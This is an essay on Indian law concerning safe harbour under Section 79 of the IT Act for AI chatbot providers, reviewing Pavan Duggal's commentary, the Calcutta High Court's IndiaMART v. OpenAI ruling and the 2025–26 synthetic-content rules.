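# Pavan Duggal on intermediary liability and safe harbour for AI platforms in India

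## Section 79 and Duggal's work on it

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) exempts companies that carry other people's content from liability for it, a protection known as safe harbour. Parliament gave the section its present form in 2008, long before generative AI, and Indian lawyers now disagree about whether it covers companies that run chatbots. Pavan Duggal, a Supreme Court advocate who has written on internet law for decades and now writes mainly on AI law, has joined the debate in columns, interviews and books.

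Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a doctor in Pune, and it falsely answers that a court convicted her of fraud. The doctor sues the chatbot's company for defamation. The company replies that it is only an intermediary, since the user typed the question and the software produced the answer, and that the law does not hold intermediaries responsible for what passes through their systems. Whether that defence works depends on how a court reads Section 79.

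### The text of the immunity

Only an intermediary can claim safe harbour. Section 2(1)(w) of the IT Act, as reproduced on the Income Tax Department's *Definitions* page, defines an intermediary as a person who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or who provides any service with respect to that record. The definition's examples include telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes, but not AI services. Because the definition applies to each record separately, a company can be an intermediary for some records and not others. A chatbot provider, for example, might be an intermediary for a user's question but not for the chatbot's answer.

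A chatbot that is not an intermediary would usually be an originator. Under Section 2(1)(za), the originator of an electronic message is whoever generates, sends or stores it or passes it on, or causes any of this to happen, but an intermediary does not count as one. The government has not said which category chatbots belong to. It told Parliament in July 2026 that the answer depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). In *Generative AI*, Mohapatra considers the same question, starting from a case in which the Calcutta High Court refused the marketplace IndiaMART interim relief against OpenAI.

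Section 79(1) frees an intermediary from liability for "third party information" that it makes available or hosts. It applies despite any other law, so it covers criminal charges as well as civil suits. An explanation at the end of the section, in the text held in UNODC's *Base de données sur la législation*, defines third party information as any information that an intermediary deals with in its capacity as an intermediary, which is close to circular. In practice, the chatbot company would have to show that it handled the false sentence about the doctor on somebody else's behalf, which is hard to do when the user supplied a question and the accusation appeared only in the reply.

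The company must also have played a passive part under either clause of Section 79(2). Clause (a) covers a company that only provides access to a communication system that transmits or temporarily stores third parties' information. Clause (b) covers a company that does not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. The clauses are joined by "or", so a company needs to satisfy only one, but if it relies on clause (b), it must meet every part of it.

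Officials have lately invoked the passive-role condition against social media companies. Open Magazine's *Meta Under Fire* reported, citing unnamed sources, that in August 2026 the government told Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that it might not be an intermediary at all, because its algorithms decide who receives content. In November a senior official quoted in Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) argued that a platform which ranks, promotes or suppresses posts "is no longer just a pipeline". The official said that only peer-to-peer messaging services that leave their users' content alone would keep the protection. But Business Standard's sources also said that the talks were preliminary and that the change would need an amendment to the IT Act. This is hard to reconcile with what the government reportedly told Meta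 in August, because if the Act already denied immunity to platforms that rank content, there would be little reason to amend it, except perhaps to settle a doubt.

Section 79(2)(c) requires the intermediary to observe due diligence in discharging its duties under the Act and to follow any other guidelines that the central government prescribes. Because no conjunction links this clause to the two before it, critics have long asked whether due diligence is compulsory, though the government treats it as such.

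Section 79(3) removes the immunity in two situations. An intermediary loses it under clause (a) if it conspires in, abets, aids or induces the unlawful act. It loses it under clause (b) if it fails to remove material expeditiously after receiving "actual knowledge", or a government notification, that the material is being used to commit an unlawful act. Clause (b) is written for material that is stored on a computer and that the company can take down, so it suits a post or video better than an answer that a model generates anew each time.

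Until 2015 it was unclear whose complaint could give an intermediary actual knowledge. If an angry letter was enough, a company that ignored it risked losing its immunity, so deleting the material was safer. Law and Other Things' *Intermediary liability and Safe Harbour* cites a study by Rishabh Dara, who sent takedown notices to intermediaries in that period and found that most removed too much, complying even with clearly frivolous requests. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court narrowed the term. Actual knowledge now requires a court order or a notification from the government or its agency, and the material must fall within the grounds on which Article 19(2) of the Constitution allows the state to restrict speech. The judges reasoned that companies such as Google and Facebook receive millions of requests and cannot judge each one. If the chatbot company is an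 intermediary, an email from the doctor in Pune does not give it actual knowledge, and she has to go to court or persuade an agency to act.

### Due diligence as a list of duties

The Act does not define "due diligence". The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) specifies the requirements through rules, currently the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (IT Rules).

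Rule 3 requires every intermediary to publish its terms of use, tell users what they may not post, run a complaints system under a grievance officer, and take down unlawful content once it has actual knowledge, as defined in *Shreya Singhal*. MeitY keeps revising these duties. An amendment to Rule 3(1)(d), the takedown clause, took effect on 15 November 2025, and the Digital India notice describes it as a set of safeguards to make removals transparent and proportionate. The February 2026 amendment, which deals mainly with synthetic content, requires intermediaries to remind users of the rules at least once every three months (SCC Online, 2026), rather than once a year as in the 2021 text.

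Rule 4 adds duties for a significant social media intermediary, a platform with more than five million registered users in India. Such a platform must appoint a chief compliance officer, a nodal contact person for the police, and a resident grievance officer. Under Rule 7, Section 79(1) does not apply to an intermediary that fails to observe the rules. This turns a vague standard of care into something close to a checklist, and a company that fails to appoint any of these people can lose its protection for every post on its service.

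Complying with every item in the rules may not be enough to keep safe harbour. An article on Law and Other Things about the 2011 rules found the courts divided. In *Google India v. Visaka Industries* (2016), the Andhra Pradesh High Court asked whether the intermediary had behaved as an ordinary prudent person would, which is a question of fact in each case. The Delhi High Court held in *Christian Louboutin v. Nakul Bajaj* that due diligence is broader than the guidelines, but in *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* it had treated the rules as the whole of the duty. The word "also" in Section 79(2)(c) favours the broader reading, since it would be redundant if the guidelines covered the whole duty. The article accepts that reading as plausible but rejects the idea that it creates a duty to filter content in advance. It argues that such a duty would let an algorithm supply the knowledge that, under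 *Shreya Singhal*, must come from a court order. The dispute matters for AI companies because a court that follows *Louboutin* could ask what a prudent chatbot provider would have done, whatever the rules list.

According to *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2023), litigants challenged several provisions of the rules in High Courts across the country, and the Supreme Court told those courts to stop hearing the cases while it considered the government's request that it take them over.

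### Losing immunity and being liable

Losing safe harbour only removes a defence, though news reports often treat it as a conviction. If the chatbot company fails under Section 79, the doctor still has to prove that the company published the statement, that readers would take it to refer to her, and that it harmed her reputation. The company can still plead any defence that defamation law gives an ordinary publisher. In a criminal case, the prosecutor would also have to show that the accused intended to harm her reputation, or knew or had reason to believe that the words would do so, which is hard to establish when no employee ever saw them.

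In 2021, when newspapers reported that Twitter had lost its "intermediary status", Varun Thomas Mathew wrote in The Leaflet that a company cannot lose that status by breaking the IT Rules, because the status depends on what the company does. It can lose only its protection from liability for its users' actions. The breach is also not in itself a crime, and the courts must decide whether the company committed a separate offence.

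Rule 7 makes this slightly less clear. Its closing words make a non-compliant intermediary "liable for punishment under any law for the time being in force", which can sound like a penalty for the breach itself. The better reading is Mathew's, that the phrase refers to other laws, each with elements that somebody must prove.

### Duggal's practice and writings

Duggal has written about new technologies as they have emerged. A list of his books filed with the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, for a 2024 forum includes works on cyber security law, blockchain, the metaverse and working from home. Its AI titles include *Artificial Intelligence Law*, *ChatGPT & Law*, *GPT-4 & Law*, *Law and Generative Artificial Intelligence* and *Superintelligence & Law*. The list has about a hundred entries or more, but it counts print and electronic editions separately, so the number of works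 is much smaller.

He also writes for the press. His NDTV author page, *Pavan Duggal*, describes him as a Senior Advocate at the Supreme Court with 37 years of practice and an "internationally renowned expert and authority on AI law". His Outlook author page, also titled *Pavan Duggal*, adds the title "Architect, Global AI Accountability". His biographies also name him as chairman of the International Commission on Cyber Security Law and chief executive of the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub, neither of which is a public regulator. They rank him among the top four cyber lawyers in the world, but Outlook has repeated this ranking without saying who awarded it, so it is best taken as his own description of himself.

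Duggal's columns, press quotations, conference slides and books do not deserve equal weight. The columns are the best evidence of his views, since he chose the words and had room to give reasons, though he wrote them for general readers and not for a court. A press quotation shows what he thought about an event on a particular day, after a reporter had cut it to length. The conference slides contain headings without the spoken argument. The books give him the most room, but he published them largely through Amazon and Notion Press, a self-publishing firm, so they have not passed an academic publisher's review. None of this work binds a court, and its value depends on how well it fits the statute and the cases.

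### The Twitter dispute of 2021

Duggal held firm views on safe harbour before chatbots became an issue, and he stated them most plainly during Twitter's dispute with the Indian government. MeitY notified the IT Rules on 25 February 2021, and the extra duties for large platforms took effect on 26 May. MeitY later told Parliament in *Removal of Safe Harbour Immunity to Twitter* (2021) that, as of 26 May, Twitter had not appointed the three officers Rule 4 requires.

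In The Hans India's *Has Twitter actually lost its 'legal shield' in India*, Duggal told the news agency IANS that Twitter had forfeited its immunity, its "suraksha kavach" or protective armour, as soon as the 90 days after 25 February ran out. He said people could now sue Twitter or bring criminal cases against it anywhere in India over what its users posted, and it would have to defend every case. When Savyasachi asked him in an Outlook interview about the government's charge that Twitter was operating outside the new rules, Duggal answered that Twitter's talk of "taking steps" towards compliance had no legal meaning, because a company either complies or does not.

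The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, disagreed. In remarks reported by The News Minute, it argued that neither the Act nor the rules contain any procedure for granting or revoking intermediary status, and that a company loses its immunity only when a court so determines "on evidence and legal submissions". The two positions are closer than they look. Rule 7 takes effect without a government order, as Duggal held, but someone still has to find that the company broke a rule, and in a lawsuit the judge does that. Duggal did not address who makes the finding in either 2021 interview.

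The government's conduct gave each side some support. The IT minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, wrote on 16 June that there were many queries about Twitter's safe harbour and that the "simple fact" was that Twitter had failed to comply. SFLC.in (2021), another digital rights group, examined his statement the same day. By early July, MeitY had told the Delhi High Court in an affidavit that the immunity was no longer available to Twitter, which was also Duggal's reading (Agarwal, 2021, *Twitter Stripped Of Safe Harbour Immunity Under IT Act*). Yet when members of Parliament asked MeitY what criteria it had used to remove the immunity, the ministry cited only the missing officers and Rule 7. It added that it keeps no register of intermediaries and learns of breaches when users report them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safe harbour is a status officials can remove.

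Duggal overstated the law when he told IANS that non-compliant companies "become liable for being punished for various offences" under the IT Act and the Penal Code. The phrase is close to the wording at the end of Rule 7, but a reader would take it to mean that companies are punished for the breach itself. His other statement, that Twitter was "liable to defend" each case, describes the law correctly.

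Duggal did not side with the government on everything. He told Savyasachi that breaking the rules gave no ground for banning Twitter, although officials could make business difficult for it. He also defended the company's decision to label posts about an alleged Congress party "toolkit" as manipulated media, over which Delhi Police had gone to its offices. He saw the labelling as an exercise of due diligence, though one could argue that a label modifies the information and so breaches Section 79(2)(b). The IT Rules give his view some support, because a proviso to Rule 3(1)(d) says that voluntarily removing prohibited content does not breach the passive-role conditions, and a label interferes less than a removal does.

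Then he added that Twitter could have been accused of conspiring in or abetting the posts' publication if it had not labelled them. This is much more doubtful. No court had ordered Twitter to act, and if silence about a dubious post amounts to abetment under Section 79(3)(a), the protection that *Shreya Singhal* read into clause (b) means very little. The remark does show that he expects a platform to look for unlawful content without waiting for an order.

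No court ever settled whether Twitter had lost safe harbour. ThePrint reports that the company contested the government's declaration and eventually complied. It also reports that the government has since told the Delhi High Court that X, as Twitter is now called, is "liable to lose" safe harbour over posts by the journalist Rana Ayyub. The earlier dispute was about missing officers, but the argument this time is that X had actual knowledge and failed to act, a ground that falls under Section 79(3)(b).

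Duggal has continued to take a firm line on large platforms. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose safe harbour unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for the brief removal of one of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's reels (Hindustan Times, *Meta warned of 'safe harbour' protection loss over Modi reel row*, 2026). After Meta apologised, Duggal said the apology did not release the company from liability under the IT Act, and he called for stricter accountability for large technology firms (Kanchwala, *'Indian Law Is Not Meant To Be Taken Lightly'*). He is right that an apology has no legal effect under Section 79, so the section also gave the committee no basis for threatening to withdraw the immunity if Zuckerberg refused to apologise.

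## Whether a chatbot provider counts as an intermediary

When Duggal said in 2021 that Twitter had forfeited its immunity, he assumed that Twitter was an intermediary. Whether a chatbot provider is one is disputed. Duggal has written about ChatGPT since its early months, but he has not said outright whether OpenAI, which runs it, is an intermediary for ChatGPT's answers.

### Duggal on who answers for a chatbot's output

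Duggal's *Regulatory & Governance Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, his slides for SAI20, the forum of the G20 countries' state audit institutions, includes two slides headed "Intermediary liability in the context of AI" and "Duty of care and due diligence for AI developers", with no text beneath the headings. He went into detail only about auditors who use ChatGPT, warning that it constantly hallucinates data and that an inaccurate audit "would entail legal consequences for the auditors using ChatGPT". This is ordinary professional liability, since auditors are responsible for the reports they sign, however they draft them. That does not settle whether anyone could also sue OpenAI, and it does not help the doctor in Pune, because the person who read that she was a convicted fraudster got the claim directly from the chatbot, not through a professional.

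The publisher's description of Duggal's book *GPT-4 and LAW* (2023) calls for the legal issues to be addressed "by not just OpenAI but by all stakeholders in AI ecosystem". This is about who should work on the problem, not who should pay damages, and it includes no position on Section 79. When Duggal spoke to NDTV about deepfakes, he again focused mainly on the user, asking for a new law that would make using deepfakes a punishable offence and blaming people who exploit loopholes.

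Duggal wrote about the companies in October 2025, after MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules on "synthetically generated information", meaning content that a computer makes or alters to appear authentic. He welcomed the draft in *India's 2025 It Rules Amendments*, a column for the trade magazine Digital Terminal. He wrote that Section 79 had historically protected intermediaries as long as they "functioned as neutral channels" and took reasonable care. He also approved of labelling duties for "any platform enabling the creation, storage, or distribution" of synthetic content, and of withdrawing safe harbour from platforms that overlook unlabelled material.

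Storing and distributing other people's content fits the idea of a neutral channel, but creating content does not. Removing safe harbour as a penalty for not labelling an AI-generated image makes sense only if the company whose model made the image had safe harbour for it until then. On Duggal's own account of Section 79, it never did. He could have avoided this problem by arguing that such a company is an intermediary only for what it stores and distributes, or that another law should set toolmakers' duties, but he argued neither in that column.

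By February 2026 Duggal had recognised the problem, and in *India's AI Legal Crisis* (Outlook India, 2026), written during the AI summit in New Delhi, he listed "whether an AI company qualifies as an intermediary" among the questions that courts must answer without clear guidance from the statute. He wrote that the final rules do not settle how to classify AI companies, and that they rest on a framework for platforms that host users' content, "not for companies whose core product is an AI system". Yet he also called the rules a genuine step forward, and still described the penalty for unlabelled AI content as a loss of immunity. He did not say how a court should decide a case under the present Act.

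Duggal wants a new statute for AI. In May 2026 he told ANI that the IT Act is "thoroughly inadequate" for AI (*India Needs Dedicated AI Law to Tackle Emerging Risks*, 2026). He proposed a National AI Accountability Authority that would give remedies to people harmed by AI systems, though he wanted regulation to stay minimal. He did not say whether the developer, the company offering the service or the user would pay for those remedies.

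He also argued in the Outlook India column that a victim has "no meaningful recourse under current law" if an AI system causes harm autonomously and nobody can clearly identify a responsible developer, deployer or user. This overstates the gap, because the company behind a chatbot is usually easy to identify. If that company is not an intermediary, the doctor can sue it for defamation much as she would sue a newspaper.

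### The argument from third-party information

The case against immunity for chatbot answers has a simple form:

1. Section 79 protects an intermediary only for third-party information.
2. The provider's own model produces the chatbot's answer, so the answer is not third-party information.
3. Section 79 therefore does not protect the provider for the answer.

Those who favour immunity reply that the user's prompt causes the answer. This does not refute the premise that Section 79 covers only third-party information, which is in the text of the section. But the premise is of limited use because the Act defines third-party information as information that an intermediary deals with in its capacity as an intermediary, so the court must still decide who is an intermediary.

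Mohapatra disputes the premise that the provider produces the answer. A language model generates nothing until somebody prompts it, so Mohapatra reasons that the AI is a resource, ChatGPT is the intermediary that provides it, and the user is the originator. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh, in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, offer some legal support for this view. Section 11 of the IT Act attributes messages sent by an originator's automatic systems to the originator, which seems to count against OpenAI. But India modelled the Act on the United Nations' UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Commerce, whose official guide confines this kind of attribution to messages produced without direct human involvement. A person typing a prompt is arguably involved. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh also point to Rule 3(3), added by the February 2026 amendment, which applies where an intermediary offers a tool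 that may "enable, permit, or facilitate" the creation of synthetic content. That wording suggests that someone other than the intermediary is the creator.

The wording of Rule 3(3) is weak evidence, though. A ministry's choice of verbs in 2026 cannot show what Parliament meant by "intermediary" in 2008. The rule also begins with "Where an intermediary offers", so it applies to companies that already are intermediaries and doesn't help determine which companies qualify.

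The Act's definition of an originator supports the reply better, because it includes a person who "causes" a message to be generated, as a user does by typing a prompt. But the definition also includes a person who "generates" a message, which describes the provider at least as well, and it does not limit a message to one originator. So even if the user is an originator, the provider may not be an intermediary. Another difficulty is that the definition refers to messages sent or generated "to any other person", whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question receives the answer herself. It is more natural to say that the provider sends the user a message than that the user sends herself one through the provider.

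Much also depends on what the prompt contained. If a user asks for a post accusing the doctor of fraud, the accusation is the user's and the model only words it, but if the user just asks who the doctor is, the accusation comes from the model. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh accept that when nobody can reasonably trace a false output to the user's instructions or to an existing record, the provider begins to look like the primary publisher. The reply therefore has some force when the user supplied the substance, but very little in the doctor's case.

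### IndiaMART v. OpenAI

The Calcutta High Court addressed this question on 20 May 2026 in one of the first Indian rulings on the legal status of a generative AI service. According to the law firm JSA's note on the case, *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), the online business marketplace IndiaMART sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT was suppressing links to its site while showing links to competitors. Even when users asked for products listed on IndiaMART, ChatGPT sent them to the sellers' own websites.

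OpenAI said it withheld the links because the United States Trade Representative had put IndiaMART on its 2024 list of "notorious markets", sites associated with intellectual property violations. IndiaMART answered that the list had no legal force and that ChatGPT still showed other marketplaces on it, including Taobao and Shopee. It claimed trademark dilution, disparagement, unfair trade practice and breaches of the IT Act, and asked the court to order OpenAI to display IndiaMART's links until the trial.

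The court refused, finding that no contract, statute or constitutional provision entitled IndiaMART to appear in ChatGPT's answers and that a private company has no general duty to promote another's business. It considered OpenAI's reliance on the American list an internal business decision and would not review it. An order to display the links would also have needed continuous supervision by the court. The judge noted that IndiaMART had itself blocked ChatGPT from crawling its website.

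The court contrasted OpenAI's ChatGPT, which generates its own answers from what it has learned, with a search engine, which it likened to a directory of websites where the user may find the information. It therefore provisionally viewed ChatGPT as an originator, "an active participant rather than a mere intermediary". It expressly left the final decision for trial, after technical and expert evidence. Mohapatra reports that the court regarded the classification as a mixed question of law and fact.

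JSA's title is therefore more definite than the ruling, though its conclusion calls the order only "an early judicial signal". The court's provisional view carries even less weight because the outcome did not depend on it. IndiaMART had no right to appear in ChatGPT's answers whether ChatGPT was an originator or an intermediary. The dispute was also about links that ChatGPT left out, so the court did not have to decide who is liable for a false statement. It rejected the disparagement claim because nothing had been published, and that finding would not help a provider whose chatbot had called someone a criminal.

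OpenAI's admission that it had a policy about which marketplaces to leave out may still matter at trial, because a company that wants immunity under Section 79(2)(b) must not select the information it transmits. Expert evidence could show how far such policies shape an answer, and whether ChatGPT copied a given sentence from a source or composed it.

The court also asked Parliament to create a distinct form of liability for AI platforms, divided between developers and users according to their control over the system and their part in its use. Duggal also called for an AI law, speaking to ANI on the day of the judgment. He did not mention the ruling in the remarks ANI reported, and he does not appear to have commented on it since. The court's proposal is more definite than his on what matters most to a claimant, because it at least offers a principle for deciding who pays.

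### A test by function

Ten weeks later, the government declined to adopt or reject the court's view. Manish Tewari, the MP for Chandigarh, had asked whether chatbots are intermediaries, Outlook India reports. According to *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, he also asked whether the government would issue guidelines distinguishing AI systems that only give access to third parties' content from those that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, replied in writing on 29 July 2026 that status depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs. He promised continued consultation but no guidelines.

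The answer was more cautious than the government had sounded before. In March 2025, according to Rediff Money's *X Responsible for Grok AI Content* (2025), a government source told the news agency PTI that X would be responsible for what its chatbot Grok generated and that a legal view would be ready soon. Sixteen months later, Prasada gave Parliament a test but did not apply it to Grok or any other product. Under that test, a company that is an intermediary for some purposes is not necessarily an intermediary for everything it does.

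Rajkotwala and Ghopesh have worked out what a functional test would involve. The definition's closing words cover a person who provides "any service with respect to that record", and they read "that record" as one that must exist independently of the service. The service itself can be quite active. In *Amazon v. Amway*, the Delhi High Court accepted that a marketplace could store and deliver goods and remain an intermediary, and in *Snapdeal v. GoDaddy* it took a similarly broad view of a domain registrar's services. In both cases the services related to records that third parties had created.

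On this reading, Grok may be an intermediary service when a user tags it under someone's post on X, because the post already exists, Grok doesn't alter it, and Grok replies on a user's instruction. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh say the same of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, when it answers questions about a seller's listing. They exclude ordinary chatbots, because a prompt exists only to trigger the answer. If a prompt counted as "that record", any software that processes a user's input could claim to be an intermediary.

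Their test works better on single outputs than on whole products. A user who uploads a contract to ChatGPT and asks for a summary gives the chatbot an existing record to work on. But if a user tags Grok under a post and asks about something the post barely mentions, the reply will draw little from the post. A court that followed their reasoning consistently would have to ask in each case where the disputed words came from.

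The test also affects the rules that Duggal welcomed. MeitY can make rules under Section 79, but it cannot enlarge the Act's definition of an intermediary, so Rajkotwala and Ghopesh warn that courts may strike down or narrow Rule 3(3) if it treats every AI service as an intermediary function. The labelling duties bind only intermediaries, and only intermediaries can claim the immunity. Duggal wants companies that make synthetic content to carry the duties, but he doubts that the immunity suits them. The present Act does not easily allow that combination, which is a better argument for his new statute than the ones he gives.

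Rajkotwala and Ghopesh expect private claimants to force a decision on whether a chatbot provider is an intermediary. The government will not argue that its own rules fail to cover AI companies, and the companies will not dispute a status that may give them immunity. Someone like the doctor in Pune, however, has good reason to dispute it.

### Five outputs compared

The tests give different results for different things a chatbot does, and it may do all of them in one conversation. Duggal has not analysed such cases, so the results below are not his.

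The provider's case is strongest when its chatbot searches the web and quotes a newspaper's sentence about the doctor word for word, with a link. A third party wrote the sentence, the record existed before the question, and the Act names search engines as intermediaries. The claimant can still argue that the model selected the sentence, which Section 79(2)(b) forbids, but ordinary search engines also choose what to show. The Calcutta court's contrast between directories and generators would also favour the provider, although the court classified ChatGPT as a whole and did not separate its quotations from its other output.

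The protection weakens when the model combines sources. A Munich court considered this problem in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. According to Techdirt, the summaries had falsely tied two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies, and had drawn connections that none of the linked pages contained. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. The reasoning carries over well to Section 79, though German law does not bind an Indian judge. If the newspaper reported the conviction of another doctor with the same name, and the chatbot merged the two women, no third party made the accusation.

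Translation is a harder case. Suppose a user pastes in a Marathi news report and asks for it in English. The report is an existing record, and the guide to the Model Law, as Rajkotwala and Ghopesh note, gives translation as an example of the services an intermediary may provide, so the provider has a strong claim to be an intermediary. It may still not qualify for the immunity, because Section 79(2)(b) also forbids modifying the information, and a translation replaces every word. A sensible court might hold that a faithful translation changes the language but not the information. That would not protect a provider whose model translated the Marathi for "acquitted" as "convicted", because the false statement would have come from the model, not the newspaper.

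The free-form answer about the doctor is the provider's weakest case. The only earlier record is the user's question, which contained no accusation. The Calcutta court's provisional view and the functional reading both go against the provider, whose remaining argument is that the user caused the answer. Prasada's reply leaves the matter formally open, but it is hard to name a function that the company performed on another person's behalf when its model made up a conviction.

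In the last case, a user uploads a photograph of a woman and tells the chatbot to undress her. MeitY sent X a notice in January 2026 over Grok images of this kind, and Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* asks whether a platform in X's position can use protections meant for neutral intermediaries. The functional reading initially favours the provider, because the photograph existed before the request, the original stays intact, and the user gave the instruction. If editing is a service "with respect to that record", the company may be an intermediary for the edited image, even though hardly anyone thinks it should be free to disclaim responsibility for it.

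Section 79(2)(b) is then the main obstacle, because an edit is a modification. The provider would have to argue that the user made the change and that its software was only a tool, like a paintbrush. The comparison fails on the facts, because the user typed a few words and the model generated the body. Ownership of the model also matters. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq suggests that a platform may remain an intermediary when it only hosts an AI tool that an independent company developed and operates, and treats a platform's own AI as a separate case. X has a weaker claim to protection under this distinction because the company behind Grok also runs X, as The Quint points out. If the user downloads the picture and posts it from her own account, however, X is hosting a user's post and can claim to be an intermediary for that post in the usual way.

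## What care a platform must take over AI output

A company that qualifies as an intermediary must still observe due diligence, but until 2026 the IT Rules contained no duties specific to AI-generated content. MeitY proposed some on 22 October 2025. Duggal welcomed them in two columns, which are his fullest statement of the care platforms owe over AI output. MeitY changed the text considerably before notifying it in February 2026, so some of what he praised never became law.

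### Duggal's case for the draft

Six days after the draft appeared, Duggal (2025) argued in *Confronting deepfakes*, a Financial Express column, that people can no longer trust what they see, hear or read online. He wrote that deepfakes and cloned voices damage reputations and weaken confidence in democracy. Users therefore have, in his view, a "fundamental right to be informed" when someone has manipulated content, and he regarded the label as the way to honour that right rather than as red tape.

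In his longer column, in Digital Terminal, Duggal argues that the definition of synthetically generated information matters so much because a law can govern only what it can clearly define. Indian regulation had dealt with rumours and misinformation spread by people but had no category for convincing material made by software. He called the precision of the new definition "truly revolutionary".

The argument is only partly right. Indian law already punished impersonation by computer and the publication of obscene images without mentioning deepfakes. A duty such as labelling does need a definition, because it also applies to harmless content and companies have to know what to label.

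Duggal then set out three duties for significant social media intermediaries:

1. Users must declare that what they upload is synthetic.
2. The platform must check their declarations with technical tools, such as scanning algorithms and watermark verification.
3. Once it has established that the content is synthetic, the platform must label it where users will see it, not in a footnote or disclaimer.

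Duggal saw responsibility for synthetic content as shared between "the user as actor and the platform as guardian". A platform that knowingly allows, overlooks or fails to act against unlabelled synthetic content fails in its due diligence and loses safe harbour.

Duggal conceded that all this would be hard to carry out. Platforms would have to pay for detection technology and keep updating it as the threats changed. India might need to agree on shared protocols with international bodies so that labels and metadata worked across networks and borders. Enforcement would require trained officials and digital forensics, and users would need educating. He called the rules a test of India's "capacity for regulatory execution". But he treated detection as a matter of investment and did not discuss what should happen when a detector is wrong.

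### How his account differs from the draft

Duggal applied the labelling duty to every platform that creates, stores or distributes synthetic content. Rule 3(3) of MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) placed it only on intermediaries that offered a tool for making or altering such content, so a cloud storage company without one had no duty to label. The declaration, verification and "knowingly permitted" clauses were in Rule 4(1A), which applied only to significant social media intermediaries. Neither rule covered a video site with two million Indian users and no AI tool of its own.

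The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025) blurred the same distinction when it described the draft as making social media platforms label all synthetic content. The distinction made sense because the company whose tool made a clip knows that it is synthetic, while the company that hosts it has to find out.

Duggal also presented metadata, a ten per cent label and protection against tampering as requirements for every item. The draft let the toolmaker choose between a label and a permanent identifier, but either had to be visible or audible and take up ten per cent of the item. It barred the toolmaker from enabling anyone to remove the mark, but did not require the mark to survive other companies' software, although Duggal's word "tamper-proof" suggests that it did.

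Duggal's most serious departure from the draft's text is the word "overlook". The draft deemed a large platform to have failed in due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content that broke the rules. On the natural reading, "knowingly" applies to all three verbs, so a platform that missed a single deepfake without knowing about it would not have triggered the clause. It could still have lost its immunity for having inadequate checks, because Rule 7 applies to any breach of the rules.

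Both columns refer to the amendments as proposed but then describe them as if they were in force. Duggal told Financial Express readers that "Indian law now officially recognises" synthetic content when the draft still had blanks for its commencement date. Platforms did not have to label anything under these provisions until 20 February 2026.

Duggal's praise for the draft's precision has held up worst. The draft covered any information created or altered with a computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true", which would include a photograph brightened on a phone. In *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, a post on the intellectual property blog SpicyIP, Nanda called the draft's scope extraordinarily overbroad. Duggal's Financial Express column described synthetic content as material made or modified with AI, but the draft was not limited to AI.

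### What the 2026 amendment changed

MeitY narrowed the definition to audio, visual and audio-visual content that appears real and depicts a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one. Kumar (2026), in *The Regulation of Synthetic Media in India*, points out that the test depends on what the audience perceives, regardless of the technology used.

The final text also exempts routine good-faith editing, the ordinary preparation of documents that are not false, and changes that improve accessibility or clarity, so a brightened photograph no longer needs a label. According to ThePrint's summary, the ministry's FAQ lists training materials, presentations and compressing a file for upload as examples.

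Written chatbot answers fall outside the definition. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-generated content and combating deepfakes* notes that the ministry's answers exclude pure text. Bhatt & Joshi Associates, another law firm, would still include text that produces a false document. That reading is doubtful because it seems to rest on the condition attached to the exemption for documents, and a condition on an exemption cannot expand the definition. Prasada, a minister, did include text when he told Parliament about deepfake threats in August 2026, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026), but his remark does not change the definition.

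If a chatbot writes that the doctor in Pune was convicted of fraud, its provider therefore does not have to label the sentence, even if the provider is an intermediary. The draft might have required a label, since it did not limit "information" to pictures and sound. But a label would have done little to help the doctor, because the reader already knew that the answer came from a chatbot.

According to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, MeitY dropped the ten per cent size requirement for labels without setting another fixed size, and permitted synthetic content must carry a clear and prominent label. ThePrint reported that in April 2026 the ministry proposed a stricter standard for visual content, which would require the label to stay visible for the whole duration, so a notice shown only in the opening seconds of a video would not be enough.

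Metadata must now accompany the label and is no longer an alternative to it. The rule requires permanent metadata or another technical record of origin, including a unique identifier, "to the extent technically feasible". WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, objects in *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) that the identifier shows which company's system made the content but not how it was made or edited. WITNESS wanted MeitY to require an open standard such as C2PA, which records a file's edits and secures the record with cryptographic signatures. MeitY did not, so each company can use its own scheme, which other platforms may be unable to read. Duggal anticipated this problem when he wrote about shared protocols.

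The largest addition concerns unlawful output. The draft's new duties were about marking synthetic content, so a toolmaker could satisfy its Rule 3(3) by putting a label on a malicious deepfake, although the older takedown duties still applied. Rule 3(3)(a)(i) now requires intermediaries to use technical measures, including automated tools, to prevent synthetic content that breaks the law. Nanda quotes four listed categories:

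- child abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and obscene or sexually explicit content
- false documents and electronic records
- content relating to the making or procurement of explosives, arms or ammunition
- false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive

The duty extends beyond this list. WITNESS reads the rule as covering any violation of any Indian law, which would require platforms to filter out in advance content whose legality courts often take years to decide. The duty also applies to services that help spread synthetic content, not only those that help make it, and CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, describes it the same way.

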